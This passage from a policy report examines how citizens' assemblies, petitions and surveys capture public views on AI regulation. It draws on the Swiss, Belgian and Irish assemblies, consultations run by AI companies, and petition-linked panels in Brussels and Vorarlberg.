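| 160 | ±8 points | About 1 in 150 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | Almost none |

The median event in the OECD's database has 40 participants, and three quarters have fewer than 78. Robert Dahl, who proposed such assemblies decades ago, had about 1,000 people in mind. Quotas for age, sex, region or education reduce the margin of error a little if opinions differ between those groups. A quota for age hardly helps if old and young people think much the same about AI licences.

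Small groups may be missing from an assembly altogether. A group that makes up 1 per cent of adults would have no member in about two thirds of assemblies of 40. An assembly could easily discuss rules that affect illustrators or people rejected by recruitment software without including any of them.

Advocates of assemblies care more about the members' final views, but Spada and Peixoto argue that a single assembly is also weak evidence of what an informed public would think. One persuasive member or one confusing expert can sway a group, so another 40 people with the same briefing might reach a different conclusion. To correct for this, organisers would have to draw a large sample, split it into several assemblies and average the results. Spada and Peixoto know of no one who has done this. Averaging would be feasible if every group ranked the same options, but much harder if each wrote its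 own proposals, as most citizens' assemblies do.

Several handbooks, including the OECD's, suggest that an assembly adopt only recommendations that about 80 per cent of members support, which is 32 votes in a group of 40. If the public were evenly split, a random group would almost never have 32 members on one side before the discussion, so the rule protects well against an unlucky draw. It protects less well when the people who volunteer lean one way, and it lets nine members block a proposal that most people want.

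### Pay, childcare and home visits

Organisers can make it easier to take part. The organisers of a Canadian citizens' jury on funding drugs for very rare diseases sent 3,000 letters and offered jurors 400 Canadian dollars, plus accommodation or help with transport, according to *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion*. The Good Council offered payment, childcare and interpreters.

Payment and childcare help people who otherwise couldn't spare the time, but the Good Council's volunteers were still more politically active than the public. Of the reasons Jacquet found for refusing to take part, these measures mainly address clashing dates. Spada and Peixoto also warn that nobody knows whether large payments would introduce new biases. Large payments might attract people who come mainly for the money, but that could be an improvement, since assemblies tend to miss people with little interest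 in politics.

Changing the invitation letter costs almost nothing. Bechtold and colleagues randomly sent out three versions. The usual one asked for people's ideas and solutions, while another stressed that organisers wanted to hear different views, including those of people who are seldom heard. The letter stressing different views raised acceptance by about 17 per cent, which is well under 17 percentage points because the acceptance rate was low. The members it recruited felt less in control of their lives than those recruited by the usual letter, which closed a little under a third of the gap with the public. But they report that it appealed mainly to people with the school-leaving certificate, who were already the most likely to accept.

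Some organisers visit people who haven't replied to an invitation. A visitor can reassure someone who thinks she knows too little to take part, which a payment can't do. ifok, a German firm that runs citizens' assemblies, reports in *Overcoming hurdles to participation* that people who rarely take part in politics benefit most from attending. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it cites the evaluation of a separate project, Hallo Bundestag.

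Visiting all 9,600 people who declined would cost too much. Organisers could visit a random 200 of them and give any who agreed to take part a fair share of the places. They could ask those who still declined two or three questions on the doorstep, to find out whether people who declined think differently about AI from people who accepted.

Compulsory service would do the most to make citizens' assemblies representative, but even American juries, where service is required by law, tend to have too many white, older and educated members.

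### The Swiss assembly on AI

In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on how the assembly recruited members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age group and sex. A letter to these addresses asked people to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend for four days.

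Of the people invited, 734 (10.5 per cent) answered the questionnaire, and 177 (2.5 per cent) were also willing and available. Organisers then filled the 40 places by a weighted draw, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match targets for age, sex, education and political position as closely as possible. They replaced anyone who dropped out in the same way.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
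| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Left (0 to 3 on a 10-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4 to 7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated than the survey respondents and less often on the right, and the draw corrected much of this. Only 37 members gave their political position, so the remaining difference on the right amounts to about one person. The draw did less well by region. Jura supplied eight of the 40 members, although its population justified only one or two. More than a third of French-speaking Swiss people live in Vaud, but both the survey and the assembly had too few people from there.

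The draw had no target for civic engagement. The EPFL AI Center describes the members as strongly engaged and regular voters in referendums. Very few were unemployed, so the assembly probably included few people who had recently lost a job to automation.

The survey's respondents were fairly evenly divided about AI's effect on society, with 37 per cent positive, 30 per cent neutral and 31 per cent negative. Seventy per cent wanted public authorities to regulate the development of AI strictly, and 27 per cent didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. But nearly nine in ten people didn't reply, so the survey wasn't representative. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who knew little about AI. The share of respondents who had used an AI tool, 87 per cent, is therefore probably higher than the share in the region as a whole.

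The report compares the members with other survey respondents by canton, education and politics, but not by opinion of AI, so it is harder to tell how their opinions compared. All the members had filled in the questionnaire, so the organisers could have checked whether they were keener on AI than other respondents before the first session.

In an exit survey, 39 members reported on average that they had become more favourable towards AI. They ended up more favourable than the respondents if both groups started with the same views, but may have ended up close to them if members started out warier. Members may have changed their minds because they learned more or because of who taught them, since the AI center's co-director gave the opening talk. They rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which makes deliberate bias unlikely but doesn't rule out an effect from the choice of speakers.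 The 137 volunteers who weren't selected could have served as a comparison group, as unselected volunteers did in the Good Council study.

The members' priorities are also hard to compare with the survey's. Respondents could choose two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and 68 per cent chose protecting personal data, while preventing unemployment received 9 per cent of all choices. The members made work one of their five themes, but someone limited to two choices may leave out a subject they would include in a list of five.

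### Compared with petitions and surveys

An assembly matches the population on the traits used for its quotas much better than the signers of a typical petition do. In Germany, for example, an education quota would give about 12 of 40 places to people with only the basic school-leaving certificate, who were almost absent from the survey of Bundestag portal users. An assembly can also include opponents of a proposal.

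It is much harder for campaigners to fill a citizens' assembly with their supporters than to get them to sign an e-petition. Protect the Wild, for example, has about 140,000 email subscribers, or about 1 in 390 British adults if all of them live in Britain. A random draw of 10,000 adults would include about 25 subscribers. Even if all 25 volunteered alongside 400 other people, they would get only two or three places in a 40-person assembly.

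A representative survey is better than a citizens' assembly for finding out what share of the public wants AI licences, because a sample of 1,000 has a far smaller margin of error than an assembly of 40. Answering a survey also takes less effort. In Switzerland, four times as many people answered the questionnaire as volunteered for the assembly, and the volunteers were the less typical group. Pollsters can also weight the answers to partly correct for people who don't reply, but organisers can't weight an assembly's votes because members expect one vote each.

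Petitions are better than citizens' assemblies or polls at raising a problem that affects few people. An assembly of 40 would probably have no member who had experienced the problem, and a pollster wouldn't think to ask about it.

An assembly is the best of the three for learning what an informed public might think, but its answer is rough because it comes from one small group of volunteers. Organisers could make the result easier to interpret by asking members, unselected volunteers and a representative sample of the public the same few questions before the first session. If 66 per cent of members and 60 per cent of the public already wanted licences, a minister would know that some of the final majority's support for them predated the assembly.

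## What assemblies on AI have produced

In 2024 and 2025, a Belgian ministry, an Irish patients' group and a Swiss university each asked a few dozen people chosen by lot what to do about AI. The Belgian panel's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (Belgium's EU presidency, 2024), contains the members' conclusions and the organisers' account of the process. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes the Irish jury.

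| | Belgium, 2024 | Ireland, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convenor | Foreign ministry, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council | IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
| Question | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European players should focus on for five years | Whether Ireland should use more AI in health care | None beyond AI in general; members chose the issues |
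| Members | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Time | Three weekends | Six online sessions and a weekend | Two weekends |
| Output | 9 key messages | 25 recommendations | 20 proposals |
| Duty to reply | None | None | None |

The Irish jurors were more self-selected than the Belgian and Swiss participants. Any adult living in Ireland could apply, according to the broadcaster RTÉ, and the organisers drew 24 people from 371 applications. The Belgian and Swiss organisers instead wrote to randomly chosen people.

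### What the members agreed on

All three groups wanted people to stay in charge. The Irish jurors thought that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. The Swiss members opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. The Belgians thought it wasn't enough for a doctor or a soldier to approve a decision at the end, and wanted people involved from the choice of data onwards.

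Assembly members also wanted to know when someone is using AI. The Irish jury recommended that patients have a right to be told when AI is used in their care and, where feasible, a choice of care without it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citizens jury calls for regulation in AI for healthcare*. The Belgians wanted the media and political parties to disclose their use of AI, with penalties if they don't.

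Each group asked for more public control too. The Irish jurors called for a regulator that could license AI systems and punish breaches, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints. The Swiss members proposed a federal AI office and an independent audit body. The Belgians wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules.

A survey could have found most of this for much less money. Before the Swiss assembly met, 90 per cent of respondents to its questionnaire already wanted AI systems to always tell users that they are machines, and most wanted strict regulation. The assemblies were more useful where they turned a general wish into a specific demand. "Human oversight" is easy to agree with, but the Belgian panel's version would not allow a doctor simply to sign off a diagnosis made by software.

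### Where they differed

The Belgians suggested labelling works and images made with AI, while the Swiss proposed a label for works made by people. A label for AI images depends on the cooperation of whoever makes them, including people who want to deceive. A label for human work requires creators, such as illustrators, to be willing and able to prove that they made it themselves.

They also disagreed about who should pay for job losses. The Swiss members wanted to tax or charge providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The Belgians proposed taxing only the profits from AI, so as not to hold back growing businesses, and thought a universal basic income worth exploring. They admitted they had no developed view of the economy and asked for another panel on it. One member doubted that the subject belonged in the report.

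The Belgian conclusions were the broadest. The panel wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high-risk under its AI Act, to help several European AI companies grow instead of creating one champion, and to seek global agreements on AI in war. It suggested starting these agreements with willing countries, as happened with landmines.

The Irish jury had a narrower question and a stricter voting rule. Jurors could love, like, live with, lament or loathe a proposal, and it passed if at least 80 per cent chose "live with" or better. With all 24 voting, five objectors could block a proposal. One about assessing the use of AI in mental health treatment failed, according to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland*. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions that the jury also produced a minority report, so readers can see that the 25 recommendations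 don't cover all the jurors' views.

Health care lends itself to this method, because members can picture themselves as patients. An Australian jury on the same subject produced ten categories of recommendation, including fairness, patients' rights, data and open source software, according to *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

None of the three European groups proposed a limit on how powerful a model companies may build. This is odd in the Swiss case, because 63 per cent of survey respondents were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents chose policy priorities, 21 per cent of all choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, more than twice the share for preventing unemployment. The Swiss members made work one of their five themes, but not uncontrollable AI, although in their opening message they asked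 for limits on what AI may decide by itself. They may have thought, like people who don't sign a petition against superintelligence, that their own government could do little about it. The subject may also have come up too little in the talks. Either way, a minister who wants to know what informed citizens think about licensing the most powerful models would have to ask them directly.

### Who chose the question and the speakers

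An organiser can influence an assembly through the questions it asks. The Belgian government wanted its EU presidency to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and strategic autonomy. It then asked the panel what European players should focus on, and the panel replied that they should invest more in AI. The members may well have believed this anyway, but a question about what Europe should avoid would probably have drawn different answers.

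The Belgian organisers tried to limit their influence. They gave no opening lecture on the challenges of AI because they thought it would impose a framework. Members instead tried out 15 AI applications, chose their own themes and put questions to the speakers. But demonstrations also impose a framework, because showing how AI can help with tasks such as health care or job placement presents it mainly as a useful product.

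The Belgian members became much more favourable to AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 over the three weekends. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though they warned in writing about unemployment and lost pay. Like the Swiss members, they may have learned more or been influenced by the choice of speakers and demonstrations, and their organisers also reported no comparison group.

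A Microsoft employee was one of seven members of the committee that oversaw the Belgian panel, and two more were among the 35 people listed as speakers or advisers. The list also includes someone from Agoria, the technology industry's federation, but nobody identified as representing a trade union. The organisers also used the panel to test Microsoft software for transcribing and summarising discussions, and judged it "highly effective".

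Microsoft seems to have gained little from its involvement. The panel called monopolies unsustainable and a danger to democracy, and complained that a few mostly non-European companies decide where AI is going. That is decent evidence that the members could resist the influence of their surroundings. It is weaker evidence about subjects on which they weren't already suspicious of big companies and would have needed a critic present to raise the problem.

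The clearest conflict of interest was in Switzerland. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, hosted and co-funded the assembly, and Marcel Salathé of its AI Center spoke on both of the first two days, partly about Swiss AI projects. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and their proposal named EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped build, as examples of what to fund.

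The members might have made the same proposal after hearing from other speakers. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so. The EPFL AI Center also had Demoscan, an independent association, design and run the discussions. But a finance minister would be right to give this proposal less weight than the one for a cybercrime task force, from which the organisers had nothing to gain.

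The University of Edinburgh held a similar one-day event on AI in spring 2026. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The university calls the event a "stakeholder assembly" and doesn't describe any selection by lot, so it was not a citizens' assembly. The resulting report calls for long-term funding to match the status of the national supercomputer, which the university hosts, and for the UK government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The proposal for a permanent assembly comes from people who already work on such questions, so it isn't evidence that the public wants one.

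In Ireland, IPPOSI consulted its members, other stakeholders and former jurors about the jury's topics. Its members include industry as well as patients, and many patients with rare diseases were hopeful about AI. The jury still recommended a regulator with powers to punish, which few companies would choose. The oversight panel included Richard Greene, a senior official of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health care. His role gave the HSE some influence over a jury that would advise it, but also meant that somebody inside the HSE would read the result.

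### Who had to answer

The British government replies in writing to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. None of the three European groups was entitled to a written government reply, although their members each did far more work than a petition signer.

The Belgian organisers planned a closing event on 25 May 2024 at which the federal government, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups would comment. The Belgian and European elections were two weeks later, so the ministers who received the messages might soon have been out of office. The EU had also just settled the AI Act, so the panel's demand on deepfakes came a few months too late. The members seem to have expected difficulties. They wrote that they had done their part, asked decision-makers to do theirs, and complained about the Belgian media's lack of interest.

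The Swiss organisers promised to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. The Australian jury's timetable ended with a presentation to its supporting organisations, including the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, according to University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. A professional body can change its members' practice without waiting for a law, so presenting to one may have more effect than a polite response from a minister.

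The Irish jury made the most progress with a government. It had a public grant of €59,976, according to Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system*. In February 2025 it sent an open letter to two ministers, and in April the health minister told parliament that the jury's recommendations would "help inform" a strategy for AI in health, according to the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government launched the strategy, AI for Care, in March 2026.

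The jury had asked for a national strategy by 2026 and got one, but the government's programme already included a commitment to the strategy before the jurors sent their letter. The jury had also asked for human oversight, and the minister stressed at the launch that it would be mandatory, according to the Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. On supervision, the minister pointed to guidance from an existing health-quality body, which falls well short of the regulator with licences and penalties that the jurors wanted.

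Health workers' unions complained that the strategy appeared "without adequate or any real engagement with worker representatives", according to The Journal's *‘Potential benefits but great risks’*. The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy* (2026) reports that a leader of the union Siptu wanted health care to remain "human-led". The jurors had asked for something similar. But a jury of 24 members of the public doesn't represent nurses, so a government that consults one group should still consult the other.

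### How many proposals count as adopted?

For the French climate convention, the answer depends heavily on who is counting. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations.

| Test of adoption | Proposals that pass | Share of 149 |
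| --- | --- | --- |
| The president accepted it in principle | 146 | 98% |
| It became law, by Landemore's estimate | At least 37 | At least a quarter |
| The government took it up unweakened, as counted by the news site Reporterre in 2021 | About 15 | About 10% |

The proposal on domestic flights illustrates why the numbers differ so much. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. Whether the proposal counts as adopted therefore depends on whether a weakened law qualifies. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

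Macron's promise also covered decisions that weren't his to make. He agreed to a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording, so the referendum never took place.

A respectable share of the Irish jury's recommendations resemble something in government policy, but the government may not have adopted any of them because of the jury. Nobody has published the evidence needed to tell. Ideally, a government would answer each recommendation separately, saying whether it accepts it, what it will change and by when, so that outsiders can check later.

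### Public input run by AI companies

AI companies can act on public input without legislation because they decide how their own models behave. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic's staff turned the popular statements into a "constitution", the list of principles the company uses in training.

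About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. The experiment showed that a company can use public votes to train a working model. But it was closer to a survey than to an assembly, because participants heard no evidence and didn't discuss anything with each other.

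Meta used a more deliberative method, Fishkin's Deliberative Poll, working with his laboratory at Stanford. The first poll, on bullying in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. The second, on chatbots, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, provided that users are told, which was also the condition in Ireland and Belgium.

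Companies have continued to consult the public since then, but they decide how to do so and how to use the results. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the public's version, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its staff wrote a much longer constitution with comments from outside experts and published it in January 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its own rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules where they differed. The same year, Fishkin's laboratory ran a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta.

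In all of these exercises, the company chose the questions, which were about how a chatbot should behave, and decided what to do with the answers. A company is unlikely to ask the public whether it should build its next model, and it would have a strong interest in the answer if it did.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. This independence would remove the conflict of interest, but it would leave no one with the power to carry out the result unless the assembly became so well known that governments found it embarrassing to ignore. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* takes the more conventional approach of campaigning for citizens' deliberation inside official international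 talks. In July 2026 it published practical suggestions for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Ireland's proposed national assembly

A national citizens' assembly on AI has come closest to official backing in Ireland. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and that AI would affect every part of society, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A recommendation from an all-party committee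 carries much more weight than the British petition for an AI assembly, which closed with 85 signatures.

The government has so far preferred other bodies. A week after the committee's second report, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, answered 20 questions about AI together. His prepared reply proposed a forum in which the government, unions and employers would discuss AI at work, but didn't mention a citizens' assembly (Oireachtas parliamentary record, 2026). In October he set out plans to chair a cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026) and announced the workplace forum (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026).

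The forum includes organised interests, which makes sense for questions such as retraining, but it does less for people whom nobody has organised. Eoin Hayes, a member of the lower house (the Dáil), told Martin in June about Covalen, a contractor for Meta that had blamed AI for 540 of its 720 redundancies. About 30 per cent of Covalen's workers belonged to the union. The rest might agree with the union, but they would have no direct voice in the forum, and neither would patients, pupils or people who live beside a data centre.

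Setting up the assembly would take resolutions of both houses of parliament, as Martin explained in *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025), so in practice it needs the government's support. Agreeing carries little risk for a government, because it doesn't have to accept every recommendation, as an earlier Taoiseach told the Dáil in an exchange published in Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens' Assembly on Education*. The 2016 resolution that created the assembly on abortion did, however, commit the government to respond in parliament to each recommendation. If a resolution on AI did the same, the assembly's members would have a firmer claim to an answer than the Belgian, Irish and Swiss groups had.

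Much of the law on AI models comes from the EU, so an Irish assembly would have most influence on matters that the Irish government controls, such as AI in schools and hospitals or the siting of data centres. The assembly was still only a proposal in November 2026, when Geoghegan was again calling for one, this time on AI's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

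## Systems that link petitions to assemblies or inquiries

Ireland will hold an assembly on AI only if the government wants one, but residents of Brussels and the Austrian state of Vorarlberg can request a randomly selected panel by collecting 1,000 signatures.

The argument for linking petitions to assemblies is that each can supply something the other lacks. *Between Everyday Politics and Political Elites* (Matthews, 2022) describes a growing view among scholars that no single channel can do everything a democracy needs, so different institutions should share the work. On this view, petitions raise issues, and an assembly or parliamentary inquiry examines them.

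### Brussels

Brussels has a regional parliament and a smaller French-speaking one that handles matters such as culture and education. Both can set up "deliberative committees", in which residents chosen by lot sit with MPs. The regional parliament's committees have 45 residents and 15 MPs, and the topic comes from either a political group or a proposal backed by 1,000 residents aged over 16, according to the OECD.

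Plovie (2023), in *Proposition de modification du Règlement*, sets out the rules that the French-speaking parliament adopted in March 2023. A proposal needs 100 signatures before the parliament publishes it online, and then has up to a year to reach 1,000. It must raise a general problem for debate and may not be a closed question. Advisers can reword it if the parliament approves. If the proposal reaches 1,000 signatures, the parliament considers it. The parliament can still refuse to set up a committee, but must publish its reasons.

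Residents first hold a secret advisory vote on each recommendation. MPs then vote in public, and their vote decides the outcome. Under the rules, MPs who vote against the residents' majority or abstain are invited to explain why. Voting in this order stops residents from copying the MPs' votes and lets everyone see which MPs disagreed with the residents. Within six months, the parliament's standing committee on the subject must report at a public meeting on what has happened to the recommendations and why, and the residents can respond there.

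The two parliaments held five deliberative committees in the first two years, on 5G, homelessness, the public's role in crises, urban biodiversity and work-linked training. The regional parliament opened another in April 2023 (Parlement francophone bruxellois, 2023). The scheme costs €350,000 a year, according to OIDP, a network for participatory democracy. In an evaluation cited by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, 95 per cent of MPs were positive about the residents' contribution. These MPs were judging their own parliaments' scheme, and their approval does not show that the committees changed policy.

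In late 2025, two proposals from Brussels residents, on street cleanliness and on mobility, passed the 1,000-signature threshold. G1000's *Brussels Parliament Approves Citizens' Panels on Cleanliness and Mobility* announced a panel on each. But the parliament took up only cleanliness for the time being, largely because the region had no full government or proper budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels* (2026). Mobility had also been the subject of earlier panels.

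### Vorarlberg

Vorarlberg has about 400,000 people, so 1,000 signatures is roughly 1 resident in 400, compared with 1 in 1,200 in Brussels. The state has held about 60 citizens' councils since 2006, but residents' signatures did not lead to one until 2017, according to Lederer and Lutz.

According to the state parliament's official notes to the 2013 amendment (Vorarlberger Landtag, 2013), the state constitution makes support for public participation a goal of the state but doesn't directly settle how to achieve it. Campaigners often go further and say that the constitution guarantees the right to start a council. A separate guideline governs how councils start and run, and a guideline is usually easier to change than a constitution.

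In February 2022, the group Fair Elections submitted more than 1,300 signatures for a council on electoral law. It objected to large parties overspending on campaigns and crowding out small ones. The council met that July and backed equal advertising opportunities for every party, as the group had hoped. It also recommended voting by app, compulsory political education and votes for foreigners after ten years' residence, according to Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for direct democracy. Politicians and officials liked the idea of more political education but said that votes for foreigners would require a constitutional change. The state published a participation strategy the following March, which fell well short of the electoral reform the group wanted before the 2024 election.

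Councils in Vorarlberg are cheap because they are small. The state parliament requested one on democracy, held in September 2025, and officials invited about 600 people. Twenty took part for a day and a half, and the council cost €5,361 excluding staff, according to partizipation.at's *Bürger:innenrat* (2026). The government's reply was due a year later. The margin of error for 20 people drawn at random is about 22 percentage points either way, so a council this size can suggest ideas but can't show how many people share them.

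### Gdańsk

Poland has no national law on citizens' panels, and cities write their own rules. In some cities, residents' signatures can lead to a panel. Gdańsk is unusual mainly because its mayor and council have pledged to treat a recommendation as binding if 80 per cent of the panel supports it. The City of Gdańsk describes this pledge as informal, so it depends on politicians keeping their word.

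### An inquiry that looked beyond the signers

In March 2017, the British television celebrity Katie Price, whose disabled son had suffered racist and ableist abuse online, started a petition to make online abuse a specific crime and create a register of offenders. It gained 100,000 signatures within three days and had about 222,000 when it closed early because of a general election.

In January 2018 the Petitions Committee chose to open an inquiry into disabled people's experience of online abuse. One official told Matthews that others in Parliament were concentrating on children, terrorism and the abuse of MPs, and that nobody was looking at disabled people.

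The committee questioned Price, disability campaigners, the police, Facebook, Google and Twitter. It also asked charities to help it find disabled people who might never have signed the petition. Twenty-six people came to a discussion at Westminster in February 2018. The committee then consulted on its recommendations more fully than any Commons select committee had before. That August it published draft recommendations, including a version in simple language, and took them to meetings of 8 to 15 people in Belfast, Newcastle, Glasgow and Swansea. Another 16 people attended a second Westminster meeting, and 208 answered an online survey.

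An official told Matthews that these meetings affected the committee's thinking about the recommendations, and participants also changed the words the report used for disabled people. Matthews interviewed MPs and officials but not participants, so her account of the participants' influence comes mainly from people who ran the process or worked with it.

The final report came out in January 2019. Three months later, the government published a white paper on online harms, which credited the inquiry with highlighting the extreme abuse that disabled people faced. The Online Safety Bill of March 2022 included protections against content that particularly affects people with certain characteristics. Matthews calls the inquiry's direct influence on government "moot", because ministers were already planning to regulate social media. Price's register of offenders did not become law.

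The committee's second inquiry shows more clearly what an inquiry can add to a petition. Price had started another petition to make identity checks compulsory for every social media account, and it collected nearly 697,000 signatures. In 2022, the committee recommended letting users block content from unverified accounts instead, so that people who need anonymity, such as someone hiding from a violent partner, could keep it. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave the largest platforms a duty to offer a similar option. Campaigners and other MPs had also asked for this, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

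By 2022 the site had published more than 25,000 petitions, and the committee had held nine inquiries.

An inquiry works well when a harm falls on a particular group, because the committee can seek out the people affected. An assembly is more suitable when everyone has a stake in the question and people have to weigh one value against another.

### A worked design for an AI petition

Suppose someone in Britain petitions for a law requiring companies to get a licence before training the most powerful AI models. Most parts of the procedure below exist somewhere, but no country runs all of it.

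AI petitions with 10,000 signatures would qualify for a survey. People already know this threshold because petitions that reach it get a government reply. At least five AI petitions had passed it by late November 2026, few enough to cover in one survey. Twice a year, the Petitions Committee would commission a survey covering up to ten demands, about as many as respondents could consider properly. Five places would go to petitions above the threshold and five to other accepted AI petitions drawn by lot, so that demands with little support, such as the superintelligence ban with 63 signatures, would also have a chance.

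Staff would email 2,000 random signers to ask whether they had signed. If a fifth replied, staff could use the 400 answers to estimate a 10 per cent share of false names to within three percentage points. If only 3 per cent replied, as in the Californian case, about 60 answers would still be enough to detect a petition with half its names invented. A fraudster who controlled the email addresses could confirm every signature, so staff would also look for bursts of signatures from a few internet connections. Light checks are enough because the signatures can secure only a survey question.

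The survey would ask 2,000 adults. Weighting reduces precision, so their answers might be only as precise as those of about 1,300 randomly sampled people, which gives a margin of error of about three points. Half the respondents would see only the demand. The others would also see the main argument on each side, for example that licences could prevent reckless training and that they could protect big companies from competition. A gap of more than about five points between the halves would probably mean that the arguments had changed people's answers.

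A demand would go forward with 25 per cent support. Requiring a majority would shut out minorities and demands that few people have thought about. The threshold is a judgement, and a fifth could also be reasonable. With a sample this large, a demand with 30 per cent support in the country would almost always pass and one with 20 per cent would almost always fail. If a large majority already agreed with a demand and hearing the arguments barely changed their views, ministers could respond to the survey without an assembly. If the harm fell on a small group, such as disabled applicants rejected by recruitment software, the committee could hold an inquiry whatever the level of support.

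The assembly would have 100 members. A random group of that size is much less likely than the usual 40 to start with a majority that disagrees with the public. At a 4 per cent acceptance rate, 20,000 letters would produce 800 volunteers, or eight for each place, which leaves room to meet the quotas. The survey would also supply a quota for opinions on licensing. Publishing those figures before the draw would make it harder to accuse ministers of fixing the membership.

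Members would meet for three weekends to hear the evidence, question witnesses they had chosen, and then draft and vote. As in Brussels, they would get an open question: "What, if anything, should companies have to do before training the most powerful AI models?" The Irish jury on AI in health care had a grant of about €2,500 per member. At that rate, an assembly of 100 people would cost about €250,000, though three weekends in person would probably cost more.

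Ministers would have six months to answer each recommendation, the same time the European Commission gets. British ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee's report, but they would need longer here because licensing would involve several departments. They would say what they accepted, why they rejected the rest and when they would act. A year later, the committee would check whether they had kept their promises, because the European Commission missed its own deadline on caged animals. With three months for the checks and the survey, six for the assembly and six for the ministers' answer, the procedure would take about 15 months. That is too slow for a dispute about one AI model but reasonable for a licensing law.

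### Who would still control the question and the answer?

Organised groups could easily collect 10,000 signatures. Protect the Wild's petition on data centres passed that number in three days. In Vorarlberg, the conservation group Naturschutzbund urged people to sign for a climate policy council that a group of young people had proposed.

The survey would stop a well-organised campaign from sending an unpopular demand to an assembly. The evidence for this safeguard is strong, since a sound sample measures support far better than signatures do. But organised groups could still fill the first five places with popular demands of their own. The lottery for the other five is meant to help with that, but nobody has tested it. Assembly members could also widen the question, as the Vorarlberg council did when it went well beyond campaign spending. That is only one case, and the Belgian panel on AI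 mostly kept to the question it was asked.

Governments could still ignore an assembly's answer. The French-speaking parliament in Brussels has published at least one follow-up report on the crisis committee's work, *Suivi des recommandations édictées par la commission délibérative* (Plovie, 2022), so a duty to report back can work in practice. Such a duty can also produce empty replies, like the near-identical ones Wright found on the Downing Street site. Nobody has compared similar assemblies with and without a duty to reply, so the claim that this duty makes governments adopt more proposals is a guess. A reply to each proposal would at least let outsiders check which ones the government had refused.

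A binding pledge like the one in Gdańsk would go further, but a city can promise to carry out decisions within its own powers more easily than a minister can promise a law that needs Parliament's approval. Giving MPs seats in the assembly might also help, since they would hear the evidence for proposals they later had to vote on. However, the Irish evidence for this is disputed, and MPs might dominate the discussion. The secret vote in Brussels protects residents from pressure when they vote, but confident politicians can still sway them during the discussion.

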